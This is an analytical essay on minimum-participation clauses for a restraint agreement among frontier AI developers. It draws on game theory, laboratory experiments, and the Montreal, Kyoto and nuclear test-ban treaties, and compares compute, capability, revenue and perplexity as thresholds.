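A minimum-membership clause protects early signers. With a threshold of six, the first five developers to sign each get a payoff of 0 until a sixth joins, instead of losing between 1 and 7. A developer then loses almost nothing by signing early, so one that says it would restrain itself if others did has little excuse for not signing.

A minimum-membership clause also makes each signer matter. Suppose the threshold is eight and seven developers have signed. The eighth is a pivotal party, one without which the agreement can't reach its threshold. It gets 3.5 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, because the other seven are then free to race. Without the clause, the seven might hold back anyway, leaving the refuser with 10.5. Once all eight have signed, the same reasoning applies to each of them, since the agreement stops binding the others if any one leaves.

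A ninth developer has no such reason to join, because it gets 12 outside an agreement of eight and would get 5 inside one of nine. The minimum therefore tends to become the size of the agreement, and drafters who require eight members should expect about eight. The only self-enforcing agreement in this game without a minimum-membership clause has six members, but any size from six to ten can hold together if there is a clause and everybody believes it. *Modesty pays* (Finus, 2004) lists the clause among several changes that economists have made to their standard model, which can't explain treaties with as many members as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

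Drafters can easily lose this second effect by applying the threshold only at the start. Suppose eight developers sign, the limits take effect and one developer then leaves. If the text doesn't mention departures, the other seven still get 2 each by keeping to the limits, and the leaver gets 10.5 instead of 3.5. A second developer can then leave for the same reason, and the agreement shrinks to six. To prevent this, the text has to suspend the limits whenever membership falls below eight, perhaps after a short period to find a replacement.

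The clause also delays any safety benefit until enough developers have joined. While they wait, signers may even speed up to finish big training runs before the limits apply. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges states that have signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. A contract between companies would need its own version of that rule, and a final date after which the signatures lapse.

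### Whether nine developers would walk away

A threshold of ten looks best in theory because no developer has a reason to refuse. If all ten sign, each gets 6.5, but a developer that refuses gets 0 because its refusal releases the other nine from the agreement.

But if one developer refuses to sign, the other nine are as tempted to go ahead without it as they would be if a member left, because lowering the minimum from ten to nine gives them 5 each instead of 0. The refuser would then get 13.5. It can work this out in advance, so the threat to abandon the agreement may not deter it at all.

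Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) raise the same objection in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. In their model, players first say whether they want to join a group that will force its members to contribute to a common pot. Those who want to join then vote on whether to go ahead, and a single vote against stops it. Any group large enough to benefit its members can form, up to the whole population. But to sustain a large group, players must vote down every smaller one, including those that would benefit them. Kosfeld and colleagues doubt that players who care only about their own payoff can commit to doing that. If every choice must be strictly the best one available, only the smallest profitable group can form.

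A developer can expect to gain from refusing even if it isn't certain that the others will give in. With a threshold of ten, it gets a sure 6.5 by signing. If it refuses, it gets 13.5 if the others give in and nothing if they don't, so refusing is better if the chance that they give in is above 6.5 ÷ 13.5, or 48 percent. The table gives the same calculation for each threshold.

| Threshold | Each member gets if the threshold is met | Each of the rest gets if one refuses and they go ahead | Refuser gets if they go ahead | Refusing pays if the chance of their going ahead is above |
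|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | −1 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 22% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 2 | 10.5 | 33% |
| 9 | 5 | 3.5 | 12 | 42% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5 | 13.5 | 48% |

If the minimum is six members, the threat to abandon the agreement when one leaves is entirely believable, because the remaining five would lose by going ahead. If the minimum is seven, the remaining six would gain only 0.5 each by going ahead, so a modest burden of renegotiating would be enough to stop them. If it is ten, the remaining nine would each give up 5 by abandoning the agreement.

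If the nine do give in, a second developer can refuse on the same grounds, then a third, until six are left. If nobody believes a threshold of ten will be enforced, the agreement ends up with the same six members as one with a threshold of six, but takes longer to get there.

### Making the threat believable

The members' threat to stop holding back is sometimes credible. If a single reckless developer can cause the catastrophe, the nine who hold back get −4 each, so they would stop. They would also stop if the tenth developer would take more than 5.5 from each of them. The threat therefore works against a large developer whose absence would seriously hurt the others, but hardly at all against a startup.

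In other cases, the members have to arrange to lose something if they go ahead with fewer. Each could deposit a sum worth more than 5 and forfeit it if they enter a smaller agreement. Once someone had refused, all nine depositors would want to waive the rule, so a third party with no interest in releasing the money would have to hold it.

Antitrust law could also impose a minimum membership. If a government allowed ten developers to agree on the pace of AI development only when all ten took part, nine could not lawfully keep the agreement without the tenth. Their threat to abandon it if the tenth refused to join would then be very believable, but the rule would also block a useful agreement among nine when the tenth had an honest reason to stay out.

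Repeated dealings help a little. Suppose the nine turn down a nine-member agreement for one round, losing 5 each, and this brings the refuser back. They get 6.5 instead of 5 in every later round, so they need four more rounds to come out ahead. To accept that loss, they would have to be confident that the refuser would come back quickly and that the agreement would last.

Resentment can also make people turn down a deal that pays them. Kosfeld and colleagues use a standard model in which a player subtracts from its own payoff the average amount by which the others are ahead, multiplied by a number α. With an α of 2, being a dollar behind the others on average hurts as much as losing two dollars. If at least two players have a high enough α, a group that leaves out one player can never get a unanimous vote, because at least one of those two will be in the group and vote no.

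In the ten-developer game, an outsider's payoff is always 8.5 higher than a member's. With nine members and one outsider, the average gap between a member and the other nine developers is 8.5 ÷ 9, or 0.94, so a member would need an α above 5.3 to turn down its payoff of 5. With six members and four outsiders, the average gap is 3.8, and an α of 0.13 is enough to turn down a payoff of 0.5. With seven members, the required α is about 0.7. Resentment could therefore make a threshold of seven or eight believable, but for a threshold of ten it would have to be extremely strong. A board would also find it hard to explain to shareholders why it rejected a profitable agreement out of envy.

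### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

A person who backs a project on Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, pays only if pledges reach the project's target by a deadline. Economists call this an assurance contract, and experimenters call it a money-back guarantee. A minimum-participation clause is an assurance contract in which developers pledge restraint instead of money. It protects developers that pledge early from restraining themselves for an agreement that never takes effect, just as Kickstarter's rule protects early backers from paying for a project that never gets funded.

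A minimum does less to prevent free riding. Someone who expects a crowdfunded project to reach its target without them has little reason to pledge, just as a ninth developer has little reason to join an agreement that already has the eight members it needs. Crowdfunding targets are also often set by what the project requires. A bridge can't be built with half the money, so backers have little reason to suspect the organizers of bluffing. The drafters of an agreement choose its minimum, and the members can change it later, so developers may doubt that the agreement would lapse if too few joined.

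If the target isn't reached, a dominant assurance contract also pays the people who pledged. Suppose a sponsor promises each signer 1 if fewer than ten developers sign. A developer that signs gets 6.5 if everybody else signs and 1 if somebody doesn't, while a developer that refuses gets 0. If the clause holds, signing is the better choice whatever the others do.

A larger payment can also make the clause hold. If the sponsor promises each signer 6 instead of 1, and signers forfeit the money by going ahead with fewer members, nine signers would rather collect 6 than hold back for 5. All ten developers would still prefer a full agreement, which gives each of them 6.5. The sponsor pays nothing if everyone signs, but it must be able to pay nine developers 6 each if one refuses. Each payment would be more than a developer loses by holding back, so only governments are plausible sponsors.

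A Kickstarter backer loses little by waiting to see whether a project reaches its goal, because the money stays in the backer's account until the deadline. But developers keep racing while they wait for a tenth signature, and some of the danger they want to avoid may come from the models they build in that time.

### Why parties might ask for fewer than everyone

Before developers know which of them will end up outside the agreement, a higher threshold looks better to all of them. If each of the ten has the same chance of being a member, its expected payoff is 0.65 times the threshold, which is 3.9 for a threshold of six and 6.5 for a threshold of ten. McEvoy and colleagues prove more generally that players who care only about money, and who think they all have the same chance of joining, vote for the number of members that gives the group the highest total payoff.

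Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that expect to be tempted to free-ride would accept a minimum-participation clause that limits their ability to do so. Their three-stage model determines both the threshold and the number of signers. In the model, only some countries join the treaty, and the threshold keeps it stable.

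The ten-developer game can produce a partial agreement if developers are too optimistic about their chances of staying out. With a threshold of nine, members get 5 and the lone outsider gets 13.5. Each developer prefers a threshold of nine to one of ten if it puts its own chance of being that outsider above about 18 percent. The true average is 10 percent, but companies used to competing often overrate their chances.

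A better reason is that a developer may refuse to sign whatever the terms are. Suppose each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to sign, and the agreement ends up with exactly the threshold number of members.

| Threshold | Chance that enough developers are willing | Total payoff if it forms | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 39 | 38.9 |
| 7 | 98.7% | 45.5 | 44.9 |
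| 8 | 93.0% | 52 | 48.4 |
| 9 | 73.6% | 58.5 | 43.1 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 65 | 22.7 |

Eight is the best threshold here, and ten is the worst by a wide margin. The best threshold falls to seven if each developer's chance of being willing is 80 percent, and rises to nine if it is 95 percent. A drafter who misjudged how willing the developers were would probably miss the best number by only one or two. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, similarly found that the best threshold for a greenhouse gas treaty was reasonably robust to changes in the number of countries and in how the benefits were distributed among them.

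They also found that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects, which is surprising given Barrett's pessimism about large treaties. One possible explanation is that the share of willing countries is easier to predict when there are more of them. If 100 countries each have a 90 percent chance of being willing, at least 80 of them will almost certainly be willing, but with only 10 countries there is a 7 percent chance that fewer than 8 will be. There are too few frontier AI developers for this to help much.

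A threshold of ten also gives every developer a veto, which it can trade for concessions. If the others believe that the clause is final, the last developer to sign decides whether the other nine each get 6.5 or 0, and it can ask for a large share of that. If they would go ahead without it, its signature adds only 1.5 to each of their payoffs. With a threshold of eight, the agreement still takes effect if two developers hold out for better terms.

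### What people do in the laboratory

Kosfeld and colleagues tested their model on 164 people at the University of Amsterdam. In the main version, 88 people played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 points a round. Each point put into a common pot earned every player in the group 0.4 points, or 0.65 in a second treatment, whether or not they had contributed. Players first said whether they would join an organization whose members had to put in all 20 points. They then learned how many were willing, and those who were willing voted on whether to form it.

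The payoffs resemble those of the ten developers. With the return of 0.4, each member of a group of four earns 31.5 points. In a group of three, each member earns 23.3 and the outsider earns 44. If no group forms and nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20, so players who cared only about points would accept a group of three.

The willing players mostly did not go ahead. "Institution Formation in Public Goods Games" (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006 working paper) reports how often they voted to do so.

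| Willing players | Went ahead, return of 0.4 | Went ahead, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 of 4 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 of 4 | 69% | 91% |

With the lower return, 79 of the 95 groups that formed included everyone. Players contributed an average of 10.6 of their 20 points, compared with 5.0 in a control treatment where nobody could form a group. With the higher return, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

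This is the best evidence that people will carry out the threat. Kosfeld and colleagues also describe four groups in which one player backed out after everyone had been cooperating. Each time, the other three voted down the smaller group and cut their contributions. Three of the four players who backed out came back in the next round. The fourth had backed out in the last round, so there was no later round to rejoin in. The four groups were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the threat works.

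Resentment can't be the whole explanation. With the higher return, the number of groups that went ahead fell from eleven in round 19 to six in round 20, so some players had been cooperating for the sake of later rounds. The voting rule was also a large part of the explanation, because one vote against was enough to stop a group. If the three willing players voted independently and each accepted 61 percent of the time, the group would go ahead only 23 percent of the time.

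A drafter can borrow that rule by requiring every signer's consent to lower the threshold. If nine developers each have a 90 percent chance of agreeing to go ahead without the tenth, and they decide independently, all nine will agree only 39 percent of the time. The tenth developer gains from refusing to sign only if that chance is above 48 percent. However, if one of the nine objects, the other eight could get around the rule by signing a new text without it and get 3.5 each. The rule would work better alongside deposits or a legal bar on smaller agreements.

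McEvoy and colleagues tested a minimum-membership clause with 72 people, who played 20 rounds in groups of six. In each round, the players voted on how many members an agreement would need, and could see one another's votes change for a minute before the vote became final. The most popular number became the threshold. Each player then decided whether to join, knowing how many others had already joined. If too few joined, nobody contributed and nobody lost anything.

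In half the groups, every extra contribution helped everyone. These players chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of rounds, and when they did, all six joined 95 percent of the time. In the other groups, only the first three contributions had any value, so the best result was for just three players to contribute. When three joined, each member earned 13.5 points and each outsider earned 23.5, compared with 10 for everyone if no agreement formed. These players chose a threshold of three about half the time, but the agreement then formed in only 28 of 59 rounds. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for the threshold of three.

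According to the abstract of the published version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a minimum participation clause is highly effective when the best outcome requires everyone to join, but players often deliberately block profitable agreements that would let others free-ride. A threshold below full membership can therefore fail because the last developers needed refuse to join while others free-ride, as well as because too few are willing to join.

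McEvoy and colleagues found that groups earned 87.5 percent of the maximum when everyone had to join and 68.7 percent when three members were enough. These figures overstate the benefit of the minimum-membership clause, because groups would have earned 37 and 54 percent of the maximum with no cooperation. The clause secured about 80 percent of the possible gain in the first case and about a third in the second. The experiment had only twelve groups, three for each version of the game, so a few stubborn people could have shifted the results.

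Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, studied agreements with no minimum number of members. They had 500 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten for ten rounds, and each student could contribute up to 100 points. Ten selfish players would give 5 each, but the group would do best if each gave 50. The theory predicts that three of the ten will join an agreement that does the best for its members.

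| Arrangement | Average number who join | Average contribution | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement possible | none | 12.3 | 21% |
| Members do what is best for the members | 3.5 | 12.1 | 24% |
| Members do half as much | 3.2 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Members each propose a minimum, and the lowest binds | 5.1 | 14.8 | 29% |
| The lowest proposal binds all ten, with no choice about joining | all ten | 22.1 | 47% |

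Asking members for half as much did not attract more members, although the theory predicted that it could double the membership. Letting members set the terms did attract more, but the larger the group, the further its minimum contribution fell short of what would have been best for its members. The later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), describes this as a trade-off between participation and commitment. These results suggest that cutting a waiting period in an AI agreement from 60 days to 30 may be a poor way to win signatures, but that letting companies help draft the terms might persuade one such as Cohere, whose chief executive objects to who would set the limits.

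### From laboratory groups to AI companies

The groups had four to ten members who met repeatedly and watched what the others did, much like the leading AI developers. Most of the differences between the groups and the developers make it risky to apply the results to companies, though one suggests that the minimum-membership clause would work better among them.

None of the three games includes a competitive loss. An outsider earns more than the members but takes nothing from them. If nine members go ahead in the ten-developer game, each gets 5.5 with no competitive loss and 3.5 with a competitive loss of 2. Companies that lose customers to a refuser have less to gain from going ahead without it, so their threat to walk away should be easier to believe than the students' was.

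The low stakes, however, suggest the opposite. Players in Amsterdam earned an average of €23.90 over 20 rounds, so turning down a group of three probably cost each of them less than 20 cents. People will give up that much to avoid feeling exploited, but experiments with students can't show whether a board would give up several weeks of sales for the same reason.

McEvoy's players also never had to carry out a threat to cancel, because the software canceled any agreement that fell short of the threshold. When five players had joined and the threshold was six, going ahead anyway would have earned each of them 22.5 points instead of 10. They would surely have liked that option, which real companies would have. The 95 percent success rate therefore applies to a clause that the members can't rewrite. In the Amsterdam game, where the willing players decided for themselves whether to go ahead, even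 full groups did so less often.

The players were also equal or nearly equal. McEvoy and colleagues ran versions in which three players gained 5 points from each contribution and three gained 4, and found no significant difference in how often agreements formed. The gap between those players was much smaller than the one between Google and Mistral.

Finally, every player who stayed out of a group in these games had chosen to. The players who blocked a group of three may have resented a free rider who had just turned them down, and nobody knows whether they would resent someone who had never been asked, like DeepSeek or Alibaba. Executives who would walk away from an agreement because Google refused to sign might well accept one without DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the threat to walk away will be more believable if the threshold counts only developers that have been invited.

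## Setting the threshold: how many, how large or which ones

A minimum-participation clause must specify whether it requires a certain number of signatures, signers that account for a certain share of the regulated activity, or the signatures of particular parties. Governments have tried all three in treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and nuclear testing. The ozone treaty took effect on the planned day, the climate treaty took almost seven years, and the nuclear test ban has still not taken effect after thirty.

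### Eleven countries and two-thirds of consumption

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* they have amended it five times since. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018 edition) required each member to cut its consumption of the main gases to 50 percent of its 1986 level.

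Under the UN Environment Programme's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organizations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. Enough countries also had to have ratified its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985. If these conditions were not met by that date, the protocol would take effect 90 days after they were.

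Requiring both a count and a share makes up for the weaknesses of each. If the treaty required only a count, eleven small countries could bring it into force while every large user of the gases stayed out. A few large users could meet a share requirement by themselves, and the treaty would begin as a private deal among them.

Some of the smaller choices in Article 16 are also worth copying. It bases each country's weight on a year that had already passed, so no country could change its weight by buying more or less of the gases while others were ratifying. A ratification by a regional organization such as the European Community did not count in addition to those of its member states. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for companies, because otherwise a parent and two subsidiaries could supply three signatures out of eight.

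The signers met the conditions by 1 January 1989, according to a UN Treaty Series note reproduced by the legal website Qanoon. Up to a third of consumption could have remained outside the protocol. Members could accept that partly because it restricted trade with outsiders and gave poorer countries easier terms.

The same pairing applies to some of the protocol's later decisions. Changing the 50 percent limit, for example, required two-thirds of the votes cast, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of consumption, so neither the small countries nor the large ones could decide alone. A similar rule might reassure small developers such as Cohere, because they too could block a change.

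### How Russia became indispensable to Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol, which opened for signature in March 1998, also set a threshold based on both the number of parties and their share of emissions. According to *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the treaty would take effect 90 days after at least 55 parties to the climate convention had ratified it, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Industrial countries aimed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012.

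The Kyoto Protocol's requirement of 55 ratifications did not protect countries that accepted emission limits from being bound while large emitters stayed out, because ratifications by developing countries, which had no limits, also counted. The treaty had 55 parties by May 2002, but it took another two and a half years to meet its other requirement, that the industrialised countries ratifying it account for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

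A table that accompanied the treaty gave each industrial country's share of the group's 1990 emissions. The United States had 36.1 percent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5, Germany 7.4 and Australia 2.1. Let W be the combined share of everyone still willing to join and T the threshold. Then

a party is pivotal if its share is larger than W − T

With everyone willing, W − T was 100 − 55 = 45, so no country was pivotal, not even the United States. President Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, which reduced W to 63.9 and the margin to 8.9. That made Russia pivotal and left Japan just short. When Australia refused as well, the margin fell to 6.8, making Japan and Germany pivotal too. The encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol* slightly overstates the constraint in saying that virtually every other developed country then had to support the treaty, since Canada and Poland could both have refused without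 stopping it. Once Japan and the European Union ratified in 2002, the treaty depended on Russia.

Before other countries needed Russia's signature, the 1997 text already let it emit as much as it had in 1990. Its industry had since shrunk and its emissions were far lower, so it would have spare allowances to sell. Russia gained more benefits after the United States left. In November 2001 the other parties raised the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help Russia's position on Kyoto. Russia ratified the treaty in November, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

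The link between these concessions and the ratification is plausible but partly inferred, because nobody published a bargain. The United States would have been the largest buyer of Russia's spare allowances, so its departure made the treaty worth less to Russia just as Russia's ratification became worth more to everyone else. The base year also helped Russia, because its weight of 17.4 percent came from its economy in 1990 and its emissions had since fallen by about a third.

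The 55 percent threshold was therefore too low to require the participation of the United States, the largest emitter, and this left members exposed to competition from American industry. It was also too high to prevent Russia from gaining a veto once the United States had gone. A drafter who checks only whether any country is pivotal at signing will miss a veto that arises when another country leaves.

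### Forty-four names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its text have ratified it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) calls this provision probably the most important article after the ban itself.

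The list covers every state that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in its session that year, and appeared in either of two tables of nuclear reactors published by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The negotiators used reactors as a proxy for the ability to build a bomb. Zaire qualified because it had a research reactor, so its refusal would have blocked the treaty just as a refusal by the United States would have.

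The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan didn't sign. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification under a law Putin signed on 2 November 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. India, which had objected to being on the list of required states, tested weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Ratifying states wrote in the *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) that the prospect of the treaty taking effect "remains unclear".

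Such a rule would be hard to meet even if every state were likely to ratify. If each of the 44 had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify is only about 10 percent. The states also don't decide independently. Pakistan has tied its position to India's, so one state's refusal can give another a reason to refuse.

Members can't correct the treaty's threshold before it takes effect, because they may propose amendments only after that. Until then, the states that have ratified can hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but those conferences can't shorten the list. A drafter should at least let the signers change the threshold before the agreement takes effect, even if every signer must consent.

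A looser rule would not obviously have been better. If ratification by any 35 of the 44 states had been enough, the treaty would have taken effect, but the United States, Russia and China could all have stayed outside it. The treaty would then have bound the states that had given up testing but not those with the largest arsenals. The negotiators chose a threshold that prevented this, and so far members have got most of what they wanted even without the treaty in force. No country except North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and an international network of monitoring stations is running. But members can't demand on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

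### Five developers and a threshold

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose five developers, A to E, have 30, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of the world's computing power for AI. Many small developers share the other 10 percent and will stay out, so an agreement can cover 90 percent at most.

With a threshold of two-thirds, the margin W − T is 90 − 66.7 = 23.3 percentage points. A and B are both pivotal because each has a share larger than the margin. C isn't, since the other four would still have 70 percent without it. With a threshold of 55 percent, the margin is 35 points, and no developer is pivotal.

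| Threshold | Pivotal developers | Most that could remain outside |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | none | 45% |
| 60% | none | 40% |
| Two-thirds | A, B | 30% |
| 75% | A, B, C | 25% |
| 85% | A, B, C, D | 15% |
| 90% | all five | 10% |

The right-hand column shows the drawback of the lower thresholds. At 55 percent, A and B could bring the agreement into force by themselves, leaving 45 percent of computing power outside it. B, C and D could also do so without A, and they would then be holding back while their largest competitor raced. A threshold of 60 percent is better than 55 in this example because it leaves less computing power outside the agreement and still gives nobody a veto.

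The table assumes that all five developers are willing to sign. If A announces that it will never sign, the others together have 60 percent. A 55 percent threshold then leaves a margin of 5 points, so B, C and D each become pivotal, as Russia did. A two-thirds threshold can't be met. Before settling on a number, a drafter should remove each large developer in turn and work out who would be pivotal among the rest.

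Whether a veto does any harm depends on who has it. If B, C, D and E would not want an agreement without A, then A can already stop it, and a threshold that makes A pivotal gives it no new power. Such a threshold also protects the others from being bound before A joins. But D has a tenth of the computing power, and the others could probably manage without it, so a threshold of 85 percent would let D demand concessions for a signature the others don't badly need. The threshold should give a veto to the developers whose absence would ruin the agreement, and to as few others as possible.

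The total against which drafters measure the share also matters. Montreal used world consumption, while Kyoto used only the emissions of industrial countries. If the five developers measure two-thirds against their own 90 percent of the world's computing power, the threshold falls to 60 percent of the world total, and A and B lose their vetoes. Counting only invited developers makes the threshold easier to reach but leaves out the computing power that outsiders hold. The clause could report the share of both totals.

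A threshold continues to apply after an agreement takes effect only if the text includes a rule to that effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to take effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

### What to count in an AI agreement

The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols based their thresholds on the source of the harm, which was gas consumption for Montreal and emissions for Kyoto. AI has no single equivalent measure. Members might count revenue if they fear losing customers, but if they fear a catastrophe, they should care about what a developer can build.

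| Measure | Who could measure it | Which outsiders it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | anyone who can read the list of signatures | a giant that stays out while small firms fill the places |
| Computing power | governments, through chip makers and data centers | labs that do a lot with few chips, including Chinese ones |
| Capability | testers such as Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI | new entrants, and labs that keep their best models in-house |
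| Revenue | auditors | open-weight developers, which give their models away |

A threshold based on the number of developers that sign is easy to check, but it gives Mistral the same weight as Google. It can also lead to disputes about whether a company and a lab it partly owns, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, count as one developer or two.

**Computing power** comes closest to Kyoto's tonnes of carbon dioxide, because it can be added up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could count it. Governments would measure every chip's power in Nvidia H100s, each of which performs 990 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. They would combine chip makers' records with compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and inspections to find out who has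 how many. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

A group of companies could do much less. Its embedded evaluators could check members' chips, but outsiders would not let them in, so the group would have to estimate outsiders' chips to calculate its members' share of the world total. A more serious problem is that measuring by computing power gives too little weight to Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress estimates that they have roughly 6 percent of the combined US and Chinese total. An agreement could therefore meet a threshold of 90 percent of that total without any Chinese lab signing, even though the Chinese labs are only about seven months behind.

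**Capability** reflects that danger better, but nobody can add up test scores to get a share. If three labs score 150, 152 and 155 on Epoch's index, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the world's capability each has. Capability can still decide who goes on a list, much as having nuclear reactors did for the test ban. Drafters could name every developer whose best model was less than six months behind the frontier on a stated date, according to a published index.

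A list of companies that must sign before an AI agreement takes effect would need frequent updating. A list of the companies that signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024 would have included Inflection AI, although Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months earlier, and left out DeepSeek, which matched some of the best American models within eight months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's list of required countries has stayed the same since 1996. Drafters of an AI agreement could update its list every six months until the agreement takes effect, so that companies that have fallen behind lose their veto and new rivals gain one.

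**Revenue** is the easiest measure to audit for a company like Anthropic, which sells little besides AI. Google would have to separate its AI income from its advertising income. Revenue also misses much of the threat from developers that don't sign. China's six leading AI companies earn so little that OpenAI and Anthropic alone could meet a threshold of 90 percent of the eight companies' combined revenue. Revenue is still a reasonable guide to how much business signers could lose to a holdout, because a developer that already has many customers could attract more. A drafter worried mainly about American rivals could use it.

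No single measure is enough, which is a reason to combine a short list of named developers with a share, as the Montreal Protocol combined a count with a share. In the example above, the clause could require A by name, because the others would not go ahead without it, and also require that the signatories together have at least 60 percent of computing power. A would have a veto and B would not, because A, C and D together have 60 percent. A two-thirds requirement would give both A and B a veto.

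### Perplexity as a threshold

OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when developers have to stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case in November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gives scores as log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means that predicting each token was, on average, like choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

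The limits he proposes would govern what members may do after they join, whereas a participation threshold determines who must join before the agreement takes effect. Perplexity could also set that threshold, if the clause required the signature of every developer whose model scored below, say, 0.82. It can't provide a share, for the same reason that other test scores can't.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself, and each affects a threshold in a different way.

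The scores are hard to compare between labs, and OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. Differences in how labs split text into tokens can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose lab A splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 on each, while lab B splits it into 200 and scores 0.95. Lab A looks better, but its total error over the passage is 250 × 0.80 = 200, and lab B's is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so B predicted the passage better. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead of tokens solves this, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI suggests doing so, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft has published a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It could do so because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let it use the test text, which Suleyman calls a special case.

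Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, so a drafter can't say what harm a score of 0.70 makes possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a caution from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

For this purpose, the most damaging weakness of perplexity is that it covers only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is much more capable. A list based on perplexity would miss a developer outside the agreement that had an ordinary base model but excellent later training. Chinese labs that teach their models to program by having them copy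 Claude's answers may be in this group.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 1.00 to 0.90 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half. Limits spaced evenly along the scale could therefore allow much larger jumps in ability near the bottom.

A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said that perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much recent progress has come from using chips more efficiently. A perplexity threshold would cover a developer outside the agreement that trained an excellent base model on few chips, provided somebody could test the model. A neutral body could test open-weight models on a secret text, as long as their developers publish the base model as well as the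 finished one. Among closed developers, Anthropic has not published its scores, and thezvi thinks that securities law may make it hard to do so before its quiet period ends on 14 December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic and open-weight developers would accept a perplexity cap at all. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said who would check the scores.

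### Thresholds in AI treaties and drafts

One AI treaty already has a participation threshold. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council members. That threshold is very low, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and doesn't delay anyone's models, so a government loses little to outsiders by joining early.

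The draft by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict members far more. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times that many) and would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Yet none of its fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force. The closest thing to a threshold is the initial membership of the Executive Council, which is the United States and China. Scher and colleagues write that no agreement would be viable without both.

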